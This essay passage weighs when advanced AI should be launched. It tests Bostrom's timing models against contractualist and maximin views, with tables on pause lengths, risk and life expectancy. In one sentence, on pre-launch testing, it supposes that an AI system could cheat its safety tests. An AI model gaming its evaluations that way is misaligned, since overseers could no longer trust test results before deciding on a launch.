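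The gap comes from assuming a constant death rate. Bostrom gets his 40 years by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from a global life expectancy of about 73. That is a fair average, but a constant rate implies that a 20-year-old is as likely to die next year as a 90-year-old. The model therefore overstates deaths in the early years and exaggerates the harm of a short delay. Bostrom does not correct this in the appendices. He keeps the rate at 1/40 in all but one, where it changes once, when the technology becomes available.

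The next table shows how much the death rate matters for the same 20% risk. The middle column gives Bostrom's results, and the last column gives the results of his formulas with the actual death rate.

| What counts | Best wait at 1/40 | Best wait at 0.76% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 11.3 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 13.5 years |
| The same, with life twice as good after launch | None | 2.4 years |
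| The same, with diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 4.8 years |

The longest waits in the last column are somewhat too long, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. The correction removes much of the case for launching at once, but it does not overturn Bostrom's broader claim that waits of many decades are hard to justify to the living.

The second row applies discounting, which gives later benefits less weight. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of expected life are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years are worth about 18. In the choice between now and never, the ceiling on acceptable risk drops from 97% to about 44%, because someone who discounts the distant future has less reason to risk the near future for it.

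If life after the launch would also be much better, discounting can instead favor launching sooner. An impatient person dislikes waiting for the improvement, which is why the third row has shorter waits than the second. This effect is limited because a person who dies in a failed launch gets none of the improvement, however large it is. Bostrom finds that making later life thousands of times better would change the best launch date little more than a modest improvement would.

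The last row accounts for the fact that most people value their next ten years more than ten extra years at the end of a very long life. Bostrom observes that few people would toss a coin that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. He uses a standard formula for risk aversion, with a middle value from health economics studies. Applied to undiscounted years, the formula would make 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40, rather than 35 times. Risk aversion lengthens the best waits, but the remaining risks are still high. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by a tenth a year, the best wait is 8.4 years, and Bostrom's table puts the risk at launch at 20.6%.

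### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety may not improve at a steady pace. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after developers have built the system but before they release it widely, when researchers can study the system itself and use it to help with their work. In his multiphase model, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, 25% a year for the next year, 5 or 10% a year for the following five years, and 2% a year after that.

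If the system existed today and carried a 20% risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years, just long enough to cover both periods of fast progress. If the system were five years away and risk fell by 5% a year until then, a pause of 9.4 months would be enough. Bostrom also lets the decision-maker speed up development. With a 20% risk and a system due in ten years, the best plan under some of his assumptions is to have it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This brings the launch forward by 8.7 years.

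The slogan depends on the burst of safety progress, which Bostrom assumes rather than measures. If researchers learned little from the finished system, or found problems that took a decade to fix, hurrying towards it would gain much less. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take precautions, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up and so cannot become a permanent ban. But he puts the present lead at a few months, and several of his scenarios call for a pause of 1.3 years. A longer pause would need rivals to cooperate, and he suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors.

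The right length for a pause also depends on what developers learn during it. Bostrom models a decision-maker who does not know whether the finished system's risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. She tests the system each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, and a system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%, because good results justify going ahead earlier. Bostrom acknowledges that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results. Tests are also unreliable if the system can cheat, which is one of Häggström's worries.

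Someone with a duty to rescue the dying should also look for a safer rescue. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years to launch might then make sense, because it would harm people alive today no more than a wait of less than ten years does now. Readers have complained that he treats this possibility as a variation and never estimates how likely it is. He doubts that AI short of superintelligence would quickly lower death rates, partly because new treatments need long clinical trials and then take time to spread around the world. Yet in his models mortality drops as soon as a launch succeeds. A superintelligence might shorten the trials, but someone would still have to make the treatments and deliver them to eight billion people, and many of the oldest would die before the treatments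 reached them.

### The old, the sick and the poor

Bostrom argues that a prioritarian should want an earlier launch than someone who weighs everyone's years equally, because an early date suits the old, the sick and the poor. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average, which gives them more reason to favour an early date. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries, and the younger populations of poor countries narrow the gap in remaining years but don't close it.

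The people who decide when to launch advanced AI may not share the interests of those who are dying. In a note on how delays could become endless, Bostrom supposes that the decision-makers are never very old or very sick. Each group would then gain by waiting some decades, after which a new group would have its own reasons to wait, so the dying would never get the launch date that was best for them.

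However, advanced AI cannot be launched early for some people and late for others. A terminally ill patient can take a dangerous experimental drug without exposing anyone else to it, but launching AI early for his sake would also endanger young people, who could lose seventy years of life. Giving priority to the worse off strengthens his claim to an early launch but does not remove young people's claim to be protected from the risk.

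It is also unclear whether the old are worse off than the young. An eighty-year-old has little time left but has already lived a long life. Bostrom rejects the idea that years already lived weaken a person's claim to more life. He imagines a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old with a disease that will kill each of them at thirty, and one dose of a treatment that would let either live to fifty. The younger patient does not seem to have the stronger claim. If total lifespan matters instead, people around eighty in rich countries may be the worst off, which would again favour speed. The young will benefit from decades of medical progress, and centenarians have already lived longer than most people ever will.

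Two other views of a long life favour delay. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but years beyond that add little. The eighty-year-old would then gain little from success, while the child would risk most of the years that matter most. The related "fair innings" view, which Bostrom traces to the bioethicist John Harris and the health economist Alan Williams, holds that fairness requires giving everyone a chance at a normal lifespan, so people who have not yet had one should have priority.

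These views can greatly change the answer. Suppose a healthy child has an 85% chance of reaching seventy without superintelligence, and a successful launch would make it nearly certain. A launch improves her chance of a full life only if the risk is below about 15%, compared with the 95% she might accept for 1,400 years of life. The fair-innings view does not favour delay for everyone under seventy, because a child with an incurable cancer, or a man in a poor country who is likely to die at 55, may have no other chance of a normal span. The prioritarian argument for speed grouped these people with the healthy old, but the fair-innings view separates them.

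Bostrom replies that people find extra years after seventy less attractive because old age now brings pain, illness and loneliness. If medicine restored youthful health, he sees no reason why life should stop being worth having at seventy. He cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence against the full cup argument, but it barely weakens the fair innings argument. Even if a woman of eighty values her next year as much as a child does, it can still be unfair to risk the child's first seventy years to give her more. Bostrom's best answer is that the standard of a normal life could change, since if people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably be 500 years. But such long lives would become normal only after a successful launch of advanced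 AI, so this is not a reason for today's children to take the risk of getting there.

People also care about one another. A grandmother may accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and they may want an earlier one for her sake. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out, but he gives no evidence of how strong they are. Many old people would refuse to risk a grandchild's life to lengthen their own.

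### Objections and replies

Bostrom says in a footnote that his probability of extinction could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. One reader applied this to a hypothetical procedure that is certain to kill 97% of people and will let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Out of 8.2 billion people, the 246 million survivors would have about 344 billion years of life between them, compared with 328 billion if nobody used the procedure and everyone lived 40 more years. The procedure therefore passes the simple model's test, though almost anyone would call it mass murder. The reader added that a launch with a 97% risk of extinction is even worse for anyone who cares at all about the future, because the procedure at least leaves people who can have children.

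Bostrom writes in his paper that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. In reply to a reader, he said that the simple model shows when life expectancy would rise but does not show that the risk is acceptable, so he built more complicated ones. He also suggested that killing randomly chosen people might differ morally from allowing a technology to proceed, and that egalitarians could object to the procedure because it would make people's lives so unequal.

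The distinction between killing people and letting a technology go ahead is reasonable, and non-consequentialists have long relied on something like it. But it is not part of the calculation, and it does not only favour speed. Anyone who thinks it matters how people come to die must also ask whether a developer may expose them to death without their agreement. The objection applies to the later models too, because a launch at the 20.6% risk mentioned above has the same expected death toll as a procedure certain to kill 1.7 billion people.

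Häggström's main complaint in *Full speed ahead!* (2026) is lack of consent. He says Bostrom's paper never mentions it, and he thinks a launch should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom replied to a similar criticism that the patient makes the final decision about surgery, and that studying the trade-offs can help whoever has to decide. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the calculation does not entitle developers to launch without consent.

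Häggström also doubts that the calculation reflects what people want. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a life of a thousand years, would find the question absurd and would not name 95%, 20% or even 1%. A defender of the models could say that people are confused about their own interests, but Häggström considers it unacceptable paternalism to risk everyone's life on that basis. He offers no survey to support his guess, but the burden of proof is on those who want to launch, because they claim to act for the people at risk.

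He is angrier about the restriction to living people, which he calls "a kind of deniability clause". If critics find the conclusions reckless, Bostrom can say that he was only working out what one view implies. Bostrom has said that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. He thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view, or one faction in a "moral parliament" that gives weight to several theories. He also thinks philosophers learn something by studying each component separately, and his earlier papers examined the opposite stance in the same way. This is ordinary practice in philosophy, and the paper's subtitle does mention existing people. But the abstract compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery without adding that the comparison holds only if nobody else counts, and policymakers may forget that condition.

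If the stance is only one component, the others can change the answer even when they carry little weight. Living people often want their families and culture to continue after them, and Häggström points out that the analysis leaves out his own concern for future generations. If people would give up a tenth of their expected lifespan to make the future safer, the launch in Bostrom's simplest timing model would move from 8 months away to nearly 11 years away, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%. These figures use Bostrom's death rate and an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year.

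Supporters of speed reply that people show little concern for future generations. Birth rates are falling in much of the world, and voters have put cheap fuel ahead of a stable climate for decades. This behaviour suggests that many people would not sacrifice much for strangers born in the year 3000. It is weaker evidence of whether they would accept some delay to give their own children, who would also live through the launch of advanced AI, a better chance of surviving it.

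## The case from individual complaints

Contractualists object to the sum that favoured killing 97% of humanity, because the people who die never receive the survivors' extra years. In the version of contractualism that the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle permitting it.

Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* retells Scanlon's example of Jones, a technician who has touched exposed wires in a television transmitter room during the World Cup final. He is getting very painful shocks, and freeing him would interrupt the broadcast for ten minutes. A principle of doing whatever is best overall might mean leaving him there, because so many people are watching, and Jones could reasonably reject it. No viewer could reasonably reject a principle of sparing people serious harm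 when doing so causes others minor inconvenience, because she would lose only ten minutes of football.

Two rules lead to this verdict. People may object to a principle only because of what it does to them, so nobody can object that it lowers total happiness. They must also object one at a time, so a million viewers have no stronger case than one. But Scanlon lets numbers count when claims are equally strong. He thinks a rescuer who can save either one person or two others from death should save the two. Otherwise, the second of them could complain that the rescuer had acted as if he weren't there.

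### Prospects or outcomes

Jones is certain to suffer if nobody helps him, but most decisions about AI involve risk, and contractualists disagree about whether to compare each person's prospects (ex ante) or the harms that someone or other will suffer (ex post). Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, describes a doctor with five doses of a medicine. Bernard is already ill and will almost certainly die unless he gets all five. Five other people are healthy, but exactly one of them will catch the disease and die unless each gets a dose as a vaccine. Ex ante, Bernard has the strongest claim, because he faces near-certain death and each of the others faces a one-in-five risk. Ex post, the claims are equal, because one person will die whatever the doctor does.

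Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante version. As Rethink Priorities explains his argument, this version has the advantage of permitting mass vaccination. A vaccine given to millions will almost certainly seriously harm a few of them, but beforehand it is in each person's interest to have it. An ex post contractualist finds the programme harder to justify, because the few who are harmed seem to have a legitimate complaint.

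A supporter of speed could describe launching superintelligence as a vaccination of this kind, risky but good for everyone's prospects. One difference is that doctors can stop a vaccination programme when the first patients fall ill. Looking only at prospects is also a problem, because the procedure that kills 97% of people slightly raises the average person's life expectancy. If expected years are the measure, ex ante contractualism gives that person no complaint against it.

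Suikkanen argues in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that the ex ante version gives moral weight to irrelevant facts about who people are (Bernard wins partly because the doctor knows his name), and that the ex post version gives implausible answers about socially useful risks. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents a dilemma: ex post objections make most public policy hard to justify, while a purely ex ante theory may amount to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. On his view, a child who grew up under a serious threat of extinction would presumably have some complaint even if the catastrophe never came.

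The choice also affects what a developer owes after someone is harmed. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante version cannot explain why the victims of risky but useful practices should be compensated. If a hospital's AI system kills one patient in a million while improving every patient's prospects, the ex ante view gives no obvious reason to compensate the dead patient's family.

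### Why future people's claims come out weak

Curran uses contractualism against longtermism. She grants that future people have the same kind of claims as people alive today, which sets the non-identity problem aside, and she assumes for simplicity that the size of the future population is fixed. Her argument rests on four premises:

1. The strength of a person's claim to help depends on how much the help would improve her own life and how likely it is to do so.
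2. Nobody may add weak claims together to outweigh a strong one.
3. Efforts to protect the far future improve each future person's prospects only slightly, because nobody can reliably control events so far ahead.
4. The same resources could almost certainly save or greatly help someone now.

If these claims are all true, a donor should help the person in need now. Curran thinks putting the long-term effort first would often be morally wrong.

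In her main example, a philanthropist, Arthur, can either pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. The research would halve the one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe that each of a country's 100 million people faces. On average, the research would save 50 lives and the treatment ten. But ex ante, the research improves each citizen's chance of survival by only one in two million, while the treatment takes each patient from near-certain death to near-certain survival.

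Longtermists might hope for more from the ex post version. If each citizen ran a separate risk, Arthur could expect his money to save about 50 of them, and their complaints would be as strong as the patients'. Curran replies that people do not face separate risks in a catastrophe. The AI disaster would kill all 100 million people or none, so there is no possible outcome in which 50 people die. Arthur therefore has to consider 100 million complaints against death and discount each by 99.99995%, the probability that his money makes no difference. Taken individually, these discounted complaints are far too weak to compete with a patient's.

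This reasoning has an odd consequence, which the philosopher Marina Moreno illustrates with two cases in an article in Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations* (2022). A thousand people are on a ship that may sink, and someone can lower the chance of its sinking by one in a thousand. Another thousand have a dangerous disease, and a medicine would lower each person's independent risk of death by the same amount. Each person's prospects improve equally, and each measure saves one life on average. But the chance of saving anyone is 0.1% on the ship and about 63% with the disease, so Moreno thinks the ex post view favours the medicine.

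The same distinction applies to harms. Suppose one AI launch carries a 1% risk of killing everyone, and another is certain to kill 82 million people, or 1% of humanity. Ex post, complaints against the certain deaths have full strength, while a contractualist using Curran's method would discount the complaints against extinction by 99%. The first launch would then be easier to justify than the second. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the same expected number of scattered deaths will see this as a serious fault in the method.

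### Letting some claims add up

A longtermist could accept that a million delayed passengers do not outweigh one death and still hold that more serious claims add up. Many philosophers hold such a view, called limited aggregation. They think saving ten people from quadriplegia can matter more than saving one from death, but preventing headaches cannot, however many people would have them. The difficulty is saying which claims are serious enough to count against a death.

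Curran draws a test from the work of the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. A smaller harm counts against a larger one only if a person could permissibly avoid the smaller harm instead of sparing someone else the larger one. In her example, Harry sees a child choking across a road. If he crosses to help, there is a tiny chance that a car will kill him, but he ought to cross anyway. A tiny risk of death therefore does not count against a near-certain death, so the claims of Arthur's 100 million citizens cannot be added together to outweigh it.

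The result of the test is different for the larger risks people discuss in connection with AI. Few would blame Harry for staying where he was if crossing carried a 5% chance of death. If he may refuse that risk, a claim to avoid it can count against another person's claim to life. A believer in limited aggregation may then add up eight billion such claims. Limited aggregation therefore gives little support to a donor who can reduce the risk by a millionth, but strong support to a government that can reduce it by several percentage points.

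Curran also considers defending longtermism by changing the order of the steps, so that we first ask whether the harms are comparable, which deaths obviously are, then add up the claims, and only afterwards discount for probability. Arthur would then have to fund the AI research. She objects with the example of a new flight path that would save many travellers time but expose the only inhabitant of a remote island to a minute risk from a falling plane. If the islander's possible death counted in full at the first step, the travellers' convenience would not count against it at all, and the flights could never start, however small the risk. Her reply is convincing for flights, but it supports discounting small risks and does not show that large ones are acceptable.

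Moreno goes further than Curran in the other direction and denies that numbers count even when the claims are equal. She follows the philosopher John Taurek, who imagined enough medicine to save either five people or a sixth, David, who needs all of it. No individual is better off because five survive rather than one, so Moreno favours a lottery that gives David and the five an equal chance. Some of the many future people will probably have greater needs than anyone today, which would favour helping them, but help is very unlikely to reach them. Moreno therefore concludes that her view favours the near and medium term, though it can support work against extinction if the work is likely enough to succeed.

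### Twenty-one minutes or two years

The size of each person's gain therefore matters, even to people who refuse to add gains together. Forty years is about 21 million minutes, so an effort that cuts the risk of near-term extinction by one in a million gives a person with 40 years left about 21 minutes of expected life. A pause that cut AI extinction risk from 10% to 5% would give the same person two years. The table repeats the calculation for the woman of eighty and the child of eight from the previous section. It leaves out anything people would lose by waiting and any extra years that AI might bring.

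| Cut in the risk of extinction | Woman of 80 (9 years left) | Average person (40 years) | Child of 8 (70 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 5 minutes | 21 minutes | 37 minutes |
| One in 10,000 | 8 hours | 35 hours | 2.6 days |
| Five percentage points | 5 months | 2 years | 3.5 years |

Suppose that a bed net lowers a toddler's chance of dying of malaria by one percentage point and that she would live another 60 years if she survived. The net adds about seven months to her life expectancy. Her claim is far stronger than anyone's claim to 21 minutes or 35 hours, but weaker than the average person's claim to two years, unless her poverty gives it extra weight.

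Rethink Priorities used this kind of comparison to argue that contractualists should generally support the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, over efforts to prevent extinction. The essay makes an exception for AI if the danger is large enough, it could come soon enough to threaten people alive today, and the donor can reduce it enough. In that case, work on it "clearly beats global poverty work even given contractualism". Bob Fischer and an anonymous collaborator, who wrote the essay, doubted that most people would think these conditions were met, because estimates of the risk varied so much and many were low.

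Curran stresses that claims depend on how much an action reduces a risk, not on how large the risk was to begin with, so a high level of risk does not satisfy the second condition. Someone who accepts Amodei's range of 10 to 25% may still find that her donation changes the danger by less than a millionth. A few governments that could jointly halt the largest training runs might reduce the same danger far more than Arthur could. Living people could then demand a pause for their own sake, without appealing to the interests of future generations.

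Curran also raises a hard case against her own theory. A volcano above a city of ten million people has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing them all. An engineering project would remove the danger, but the same money could save Donald, a patient in a distant city. Most people think a government should deal with the volcano, which would save 5,000 lives on average, yet contractualism seems to favour saving Donald. Curran answers that a government can justify a whole programme of disaster protection, because over many floods and eruptions it will almost certainly save someone. She admits that this argument does not justify a programme with only a 70% chance of saving anyone, and that it could justify a useless project that is part of a successful programme.

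Her other answer is more useful for AI. Engineers know that earthquake-resistant buildings save lives, and are mainly uncertain about when an earthquake will come. She thinks that with catastrophes in the far future, we are uncertain whether present efforts do anything at all. That may be true of some AI safety research. Delaying a system's launch is more like an evacuation, since it removes the danger from that system for as long as the delay lasts, provided nobody else launches a similar one.

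### People who may never exist

On Curran's account, future people's claims are weak because help may not reach them. Rethink Priorities adds that any particular future person is very unlikely to exist. Even if we know who the parents will be, there are some 700 quadrillion possible combinations of sperm and egg, because a man produces about two trillion sperm in his life and a woman has about 350,000 eggs. On this argument, a claim multiplied by such a small chance of existing is negligible.

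This argument would justify too much. A couple who plan to have a baby next year could use it to justify leaving lead paint in the nursery, because each of the children they might have is almost certain never to be born. But some child will sleep in that room, and the paint will harm whichever child it is. The ex post version avoids this problem because it identifies people by what happens to them, as in "the child who sleeps there". An ex ante theorist could also consider the prospects of whoever occupies that position. Curran doesn't need the argument about sperm and eggs, and her conclusion is stronger without it.

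Extinction is a different case because nobody will be born afterwards. Under contractualism, people may object to a principle only because of what it does to them, and extinction does nothing to people who never exist. Only people who are alive to care about the loss of art and science have a personal objection to it. In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argued that contractualists can condemn extinction for the pain, early death and distress it causes to existing people, but not because it prevents future lives or ends civilisation. On her view, an AI that killed everyone in 2035 would wrong eight billion people, but contractualists would have little reason to object if the last generation freely chose to have no children and lived out their lives contentedly.

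Curran's third premise looks weakest when applied to lock-in. She accepts that some actions affect the far future reliably, such as leaving money in trust. If a developer builds an AI to enforce its makers' values permanently, and the design works, everyone born afterwards will live under it. Their claims would need hardly any discount, and could be even stronger if the outcome were worse than death. Rethink Priorities allows that a person whose risk of 50 years of torture could be cut from 0.02% to 0.01% may have a stronger claim than one whose risk of death could be cut from 20% to 10%. But it thinks the risks of such extreme suffering from AI are probably very low, and that prioritizing them would be hard to defend to a child with malaria.

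### Endangering people and failing to help them

Arthur did not create the danger he could reduce. If he pays for the patients' treatment, the 100 million citizens face the same one-in-a-million risk as before. An AI company that launches a dangerous system endangers people who would otherwise have been safe from it, and it cannot excuse this by showing that a philanthropist could have ignored a similar danger. Curran limits her argument to reasons of beneficence, which do not include the duty not to endanger people.

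The company's alternative also differs from Arthur's. In his case, ten patients have much stronger claims, which outweigh those of future people. A company that delays a launch may only disappoint investors and make customers wait for a better assistant, and even a fairly weak claim to safety can outweigh these claims. A launch with a 10% risk of killing everyone shortens the expected life of a person with 40 years left by four years. No single customer's convenience could justify that loss, and contractualists do not let the company add its customers' claims together.

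The flight path example shows that contractualists cannot forbid every imposed risk. The islander has to accept a minute danger because he could not reasonably insist that everyone else give up so much to remove it. Part of Curran's result therefore applies to the developer, because a complaint weakens as the probability of harm falls, whoever causes the harm. But the result does not support treating a risk of several per cent like a risk of one in a million.

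The comparison is harder when the people waiting are dying. Suppose a pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5%, but a man of 78 would die before it ended. If an early launch succeeded, he would have an even chance of getting a treatment in time that gave him a very long life. An early launch therefore gives him a 45% chance of that life, while it lowers a healthy child's chance of a long life by only five percentage points. Compared one to one, his claim looks much stronger. Hers is stronger only if his chance of getting the treatment in time, given a successful launch, is below about one in eighteen. A theory of individual complaints could therefore favour speed over caution if superintelligent medicine would arrive quickly.

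The main reason to side with the child is that the launch would endanger her, while the pause would only fail to rescue him. An ambulance driver may speed for a dying passenger, but he may not take a short cut across a playground with a 5% chance of killing a child, even to give his passenger a 45% better chance of survival. A contractualist can explain this by comparing principles. If the driver could cross the playground whenever his passenger stood to gain more than a child risked, no child could safely play there. The AI case is less clear, because the child may also gain centuries of life from the launch, but she could gain them after the pause with less risk.

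A company may reply that its restraint changes nothing, because a competitor will launch a similar system a few months later. If a complaint depends only on the difference that one company makes, people would have little complaint against any of five companies racing towards the same danger, because each could point to the other four. Curran's defence of disaster programmes suggests that it is better to judge the practice as a whole. People can reasonably reject a principle that lets every company launch because the others will, even if no single company could have removed the danger by stopping.

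### What a developer may do

On this view, a developer may release a system that exposes each person to a tiny risk in return for a modest benefit, just as an airline may fly over the island. The developer has no duty of beneficence to spend money on cutting a remote danger by a millionth when the same money could save people dying of treatable diseases. But if living people face a substantial danger that the developer could greatly reduce, they have a strong claim that it should.

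A developer must not expose everyone to a risk of several per cent to earn more or overtake a competitor, and it cannot justify that risk by pointing to the trillions of people who might enjoy the results. Longtermists usually cite those trillions in favour of caution, but a company could also cite them to justify moving quickly. Both arguments depend on adding up claims that are individually tiny. The developer also must not give its system permanent control over how later people live, because everyone born under that control could reasonably reject it.

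Contractualists are most likely to disagree about launching a system for the sake of the dying. To defend such a launch, a developer would need evidence that treatments would reach the 78-year-old man in time, and would have to explain to the child why it could not have made the system safer first.

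## The case for protecting the worst-off generation

Contractualists usually give a complaint less weight when the harm is less likely. Maximin instead selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad, whether the chance of that outcome is 1% or 50%.

Philosophers use the word "maximin" for two rules that are easy to confuse. One is a rule for choosing when you don't know what will happen. A walker follows it if she takes the long way round a frozen lake because she can't tell whether the ice will bear her weight. The other is a rule of distribution, which someone can follow without facing any risk. A father follows it if he divides his estate so that his poorest child ends up with as much as possible.

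Rawls connected the two rules by asking what principles people would choose for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, which hides their class, talents and aims from them. He argued that they would use maximin, judging every society as if they were sure to get the worst place in it. They would therefore choose his difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. But a person can accept either rule without the other. In decisions about AI, the rule of choice is about whether to risk catastrophe, and the rule of distribution is about which generation does worst.

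### Avoiding the worst outcome

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, sets out the three conditions under which Rawls thought maximin reasonable: people cannot assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes, they care very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the options they reject have outcomes they could hardly accept. Rawls did not recommend maximin for ordinary decisions. He later wrote that the condition about probabilities plays only a minor part.

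The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006), in *A core precautionary principle*, argues that when all three of these conditions hold, governments should take precautions against the worst case. Sunstein quotes Gardiner's example of a choice between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knew that the chance of the bullet was one in ten million might well choose the first option, but someone with no idea of the odds would be foolhardy to do so.

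Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic. Hopster, who defends a precautionary rule for climate policy, finds that all scholars of the subject seem to agree. Without that limit, anyone could block any technology by inventing a disaster. Gardiner thought climate change and genetically modified crops both met his conditions. Sunstein remarks that the crops already look like a dated example, which should worry anyone who applies the principle to a new technology.

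Another critic, in *There is no core to precaution*, doubts that one rule can capture what careful people do and proposes a few practices from navigation instead. For example, a captain who slows down in fog is being careful, but maximin would have required her to stay in port.

### Whether AI meets the conditions

The condition that the probabilities are unknown seems easy to meet. Sunstein asks how anyone could know whether the chance of AI causing horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. The probability affects when to launch. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, if the risk falls by a tenth each year, it is best to launch at once when the starting risk is 1% and to wait about nine years when it is 50%.

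In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, an essay on how American agencies should treat extreme dangers, including AI, Phillips-Robins (2022) argues that policymakers can always quantify the risks they face. A person invited to a restaurant during a Covid outbreak may claim to have no idea of the risk, but she has to decide whether to go, and her decision reveals an estimate. Policymakers have to decide too. Phillips-Robins recommends that agencies quantify costs and benefits and also explain their reasons in words, because calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses are unreliable.

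Sunstein replies that his two Labradors also reveal estimates when they react to a mysterious noise. An estimate inferred from behaviour may still be a worthless guide to action. He seems right, but he also concedes that complete ignorance is rare, and that regulators can usually at least place a risk within some range. This is probably true of AI. Informed people disagree widely about the risk, but few of them think it is one in a trillion. We can't dismiss a risk that large, even though it is too vague to use confidently in an expected-value calculation. Sunstein notes that uncertainty can become measurable risk as people learn more, which is a reason to wait if they learn by waiting.

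People could hardly accept extinction or lock-in. But the option that maximin recommends must be tolerable, and it is less clear that delay is. A delayed launch could also kill everyone, and so could an engineered pandemic that advanced AI might have helped to stop. If extinction is a realistic outcome on both paths, maximin ranks them equally, even if the risk is 1% on one and 50% on the other. A defender of maximin would have to show that extinction is not a realistic outcome of delay, or else take probabilities into account.

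Delaying AI offers little safety to a person who is already dying. A 78-year-old man with a failing heart faces death within a few years if AI is delayed, and perhaps this year if a launch goes wrong. Sunstein points out that when two options have roughly equal downsides and one has a far better upside, people may do well to follow maximax, the opposite of maximin, and pick the option with the best possible outcome. Maximax favors the launch for this man because its best outcome is far better than that of delay.

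Rawls's condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Most Americans in the Future of Life Institute's poll called an end to disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI. People who would value such gains highly do not meet the condition, so it cannot support a permanent ban.

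A pause is different, because people who outlive it can still have the gains afterwards. How much they lose depends on how much they care about having those gains sooner. Gardiner reasoned similarly about the climate, where he thought the cost of stabilising emissions was large but manageable. After a one-year pause, nearly everyone now alive could still get any new treatments, only a year later. A healthy woman of thirty might care little about that year compared with the danger of losing everything, and future people have almost no reason to want the gains sooner.

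The condition that people care little about gains above the minimum does not hold for those who would die during the pause but would otherwise have received treatment in time. They would lose everything above the minimum, and nobody else can decide for them that this matters little. At the present death rate, more than a billion people would die during a twenty-year pause. The rule of choice therefore gives most living people a reason to accept a short pause, but that reason weakens as the pause gets longer.

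Sunstein argues that people hardly need a principle to tell them to take precautions that require almost no sacrifice. But when the sacrifice is large, he argues, Rawls's condition about gains fails, and anyone who still wants to use maximin has to defend it without that condition.

### The flight to Chicago

The economist John Harsanyi thought maximin was irrational even as a rule for one person. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, imagines a New Yorker with two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in New York, and the other is an excellent job in Chicago that she can take only if she flies there. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so under maximin she must stay in New York, however safe the plane is and however much she wants the Chicago job. Someone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a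 street or get married. In Harsanyi's view, the basic mistake is to let behaviour depend wholly on a possible disaster, no matter how unlikely it is.

Rawls would not have applied maximin to this flight, because airlines have good statistics on crashes. Sunstein makes a similar reply to economists who say that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion. He argues that their objection presupposes known probabilities, while maximin is meant for people who don't have them. But he accepts that a version of the objection works when people know the range of a probability. For example, if AI's risk were known to be between 0.02% and 0.05%, strict maximin would still treat it as decisive.

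Sunstein would ask how much worse one option's worst case is and what people give up to avoid it. In one of his examples, a regulator knows only that a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million. Under maximin, the regulator would ban it, which seems foolish if society can easily bear the loss. He also imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and many lesser disasters with known probabilities ranging from 1% to 90%. If it spent heavily to eliminate even one catastrophe, it might have nothing left to prevent a very bad event with a 90% chance of happening.

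Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse, the possible gains are not hugely different, and following the rule does not cause very large losses. Launching advanced AI meets the first condition but not the second. A permanent ban would also sacrifice too much to meet the third, though a short pause might meet it. He still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

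### Why Rawls treated saving differently

Maximin, as a rule of distribution, gives absolute priority to the worst off. Harsanyi objects with the case of a doctor who has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Maximin would give the drug to the cancer patient because he is worse off, but Harsanyi thinks common sense favours the patient who could recover fully.

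Rawls meant the principle for the basic institutions of a society and for typical members of its social groups, so he could refuse to apply it to a single dose of medicine. In the case of AI, it is also more informative to compare groups, namely generations, than individuals. If each individual counted separately, maximin would hardly distinguish between paths, since on any of them some child will die soon after birth and have the shortest life of all.

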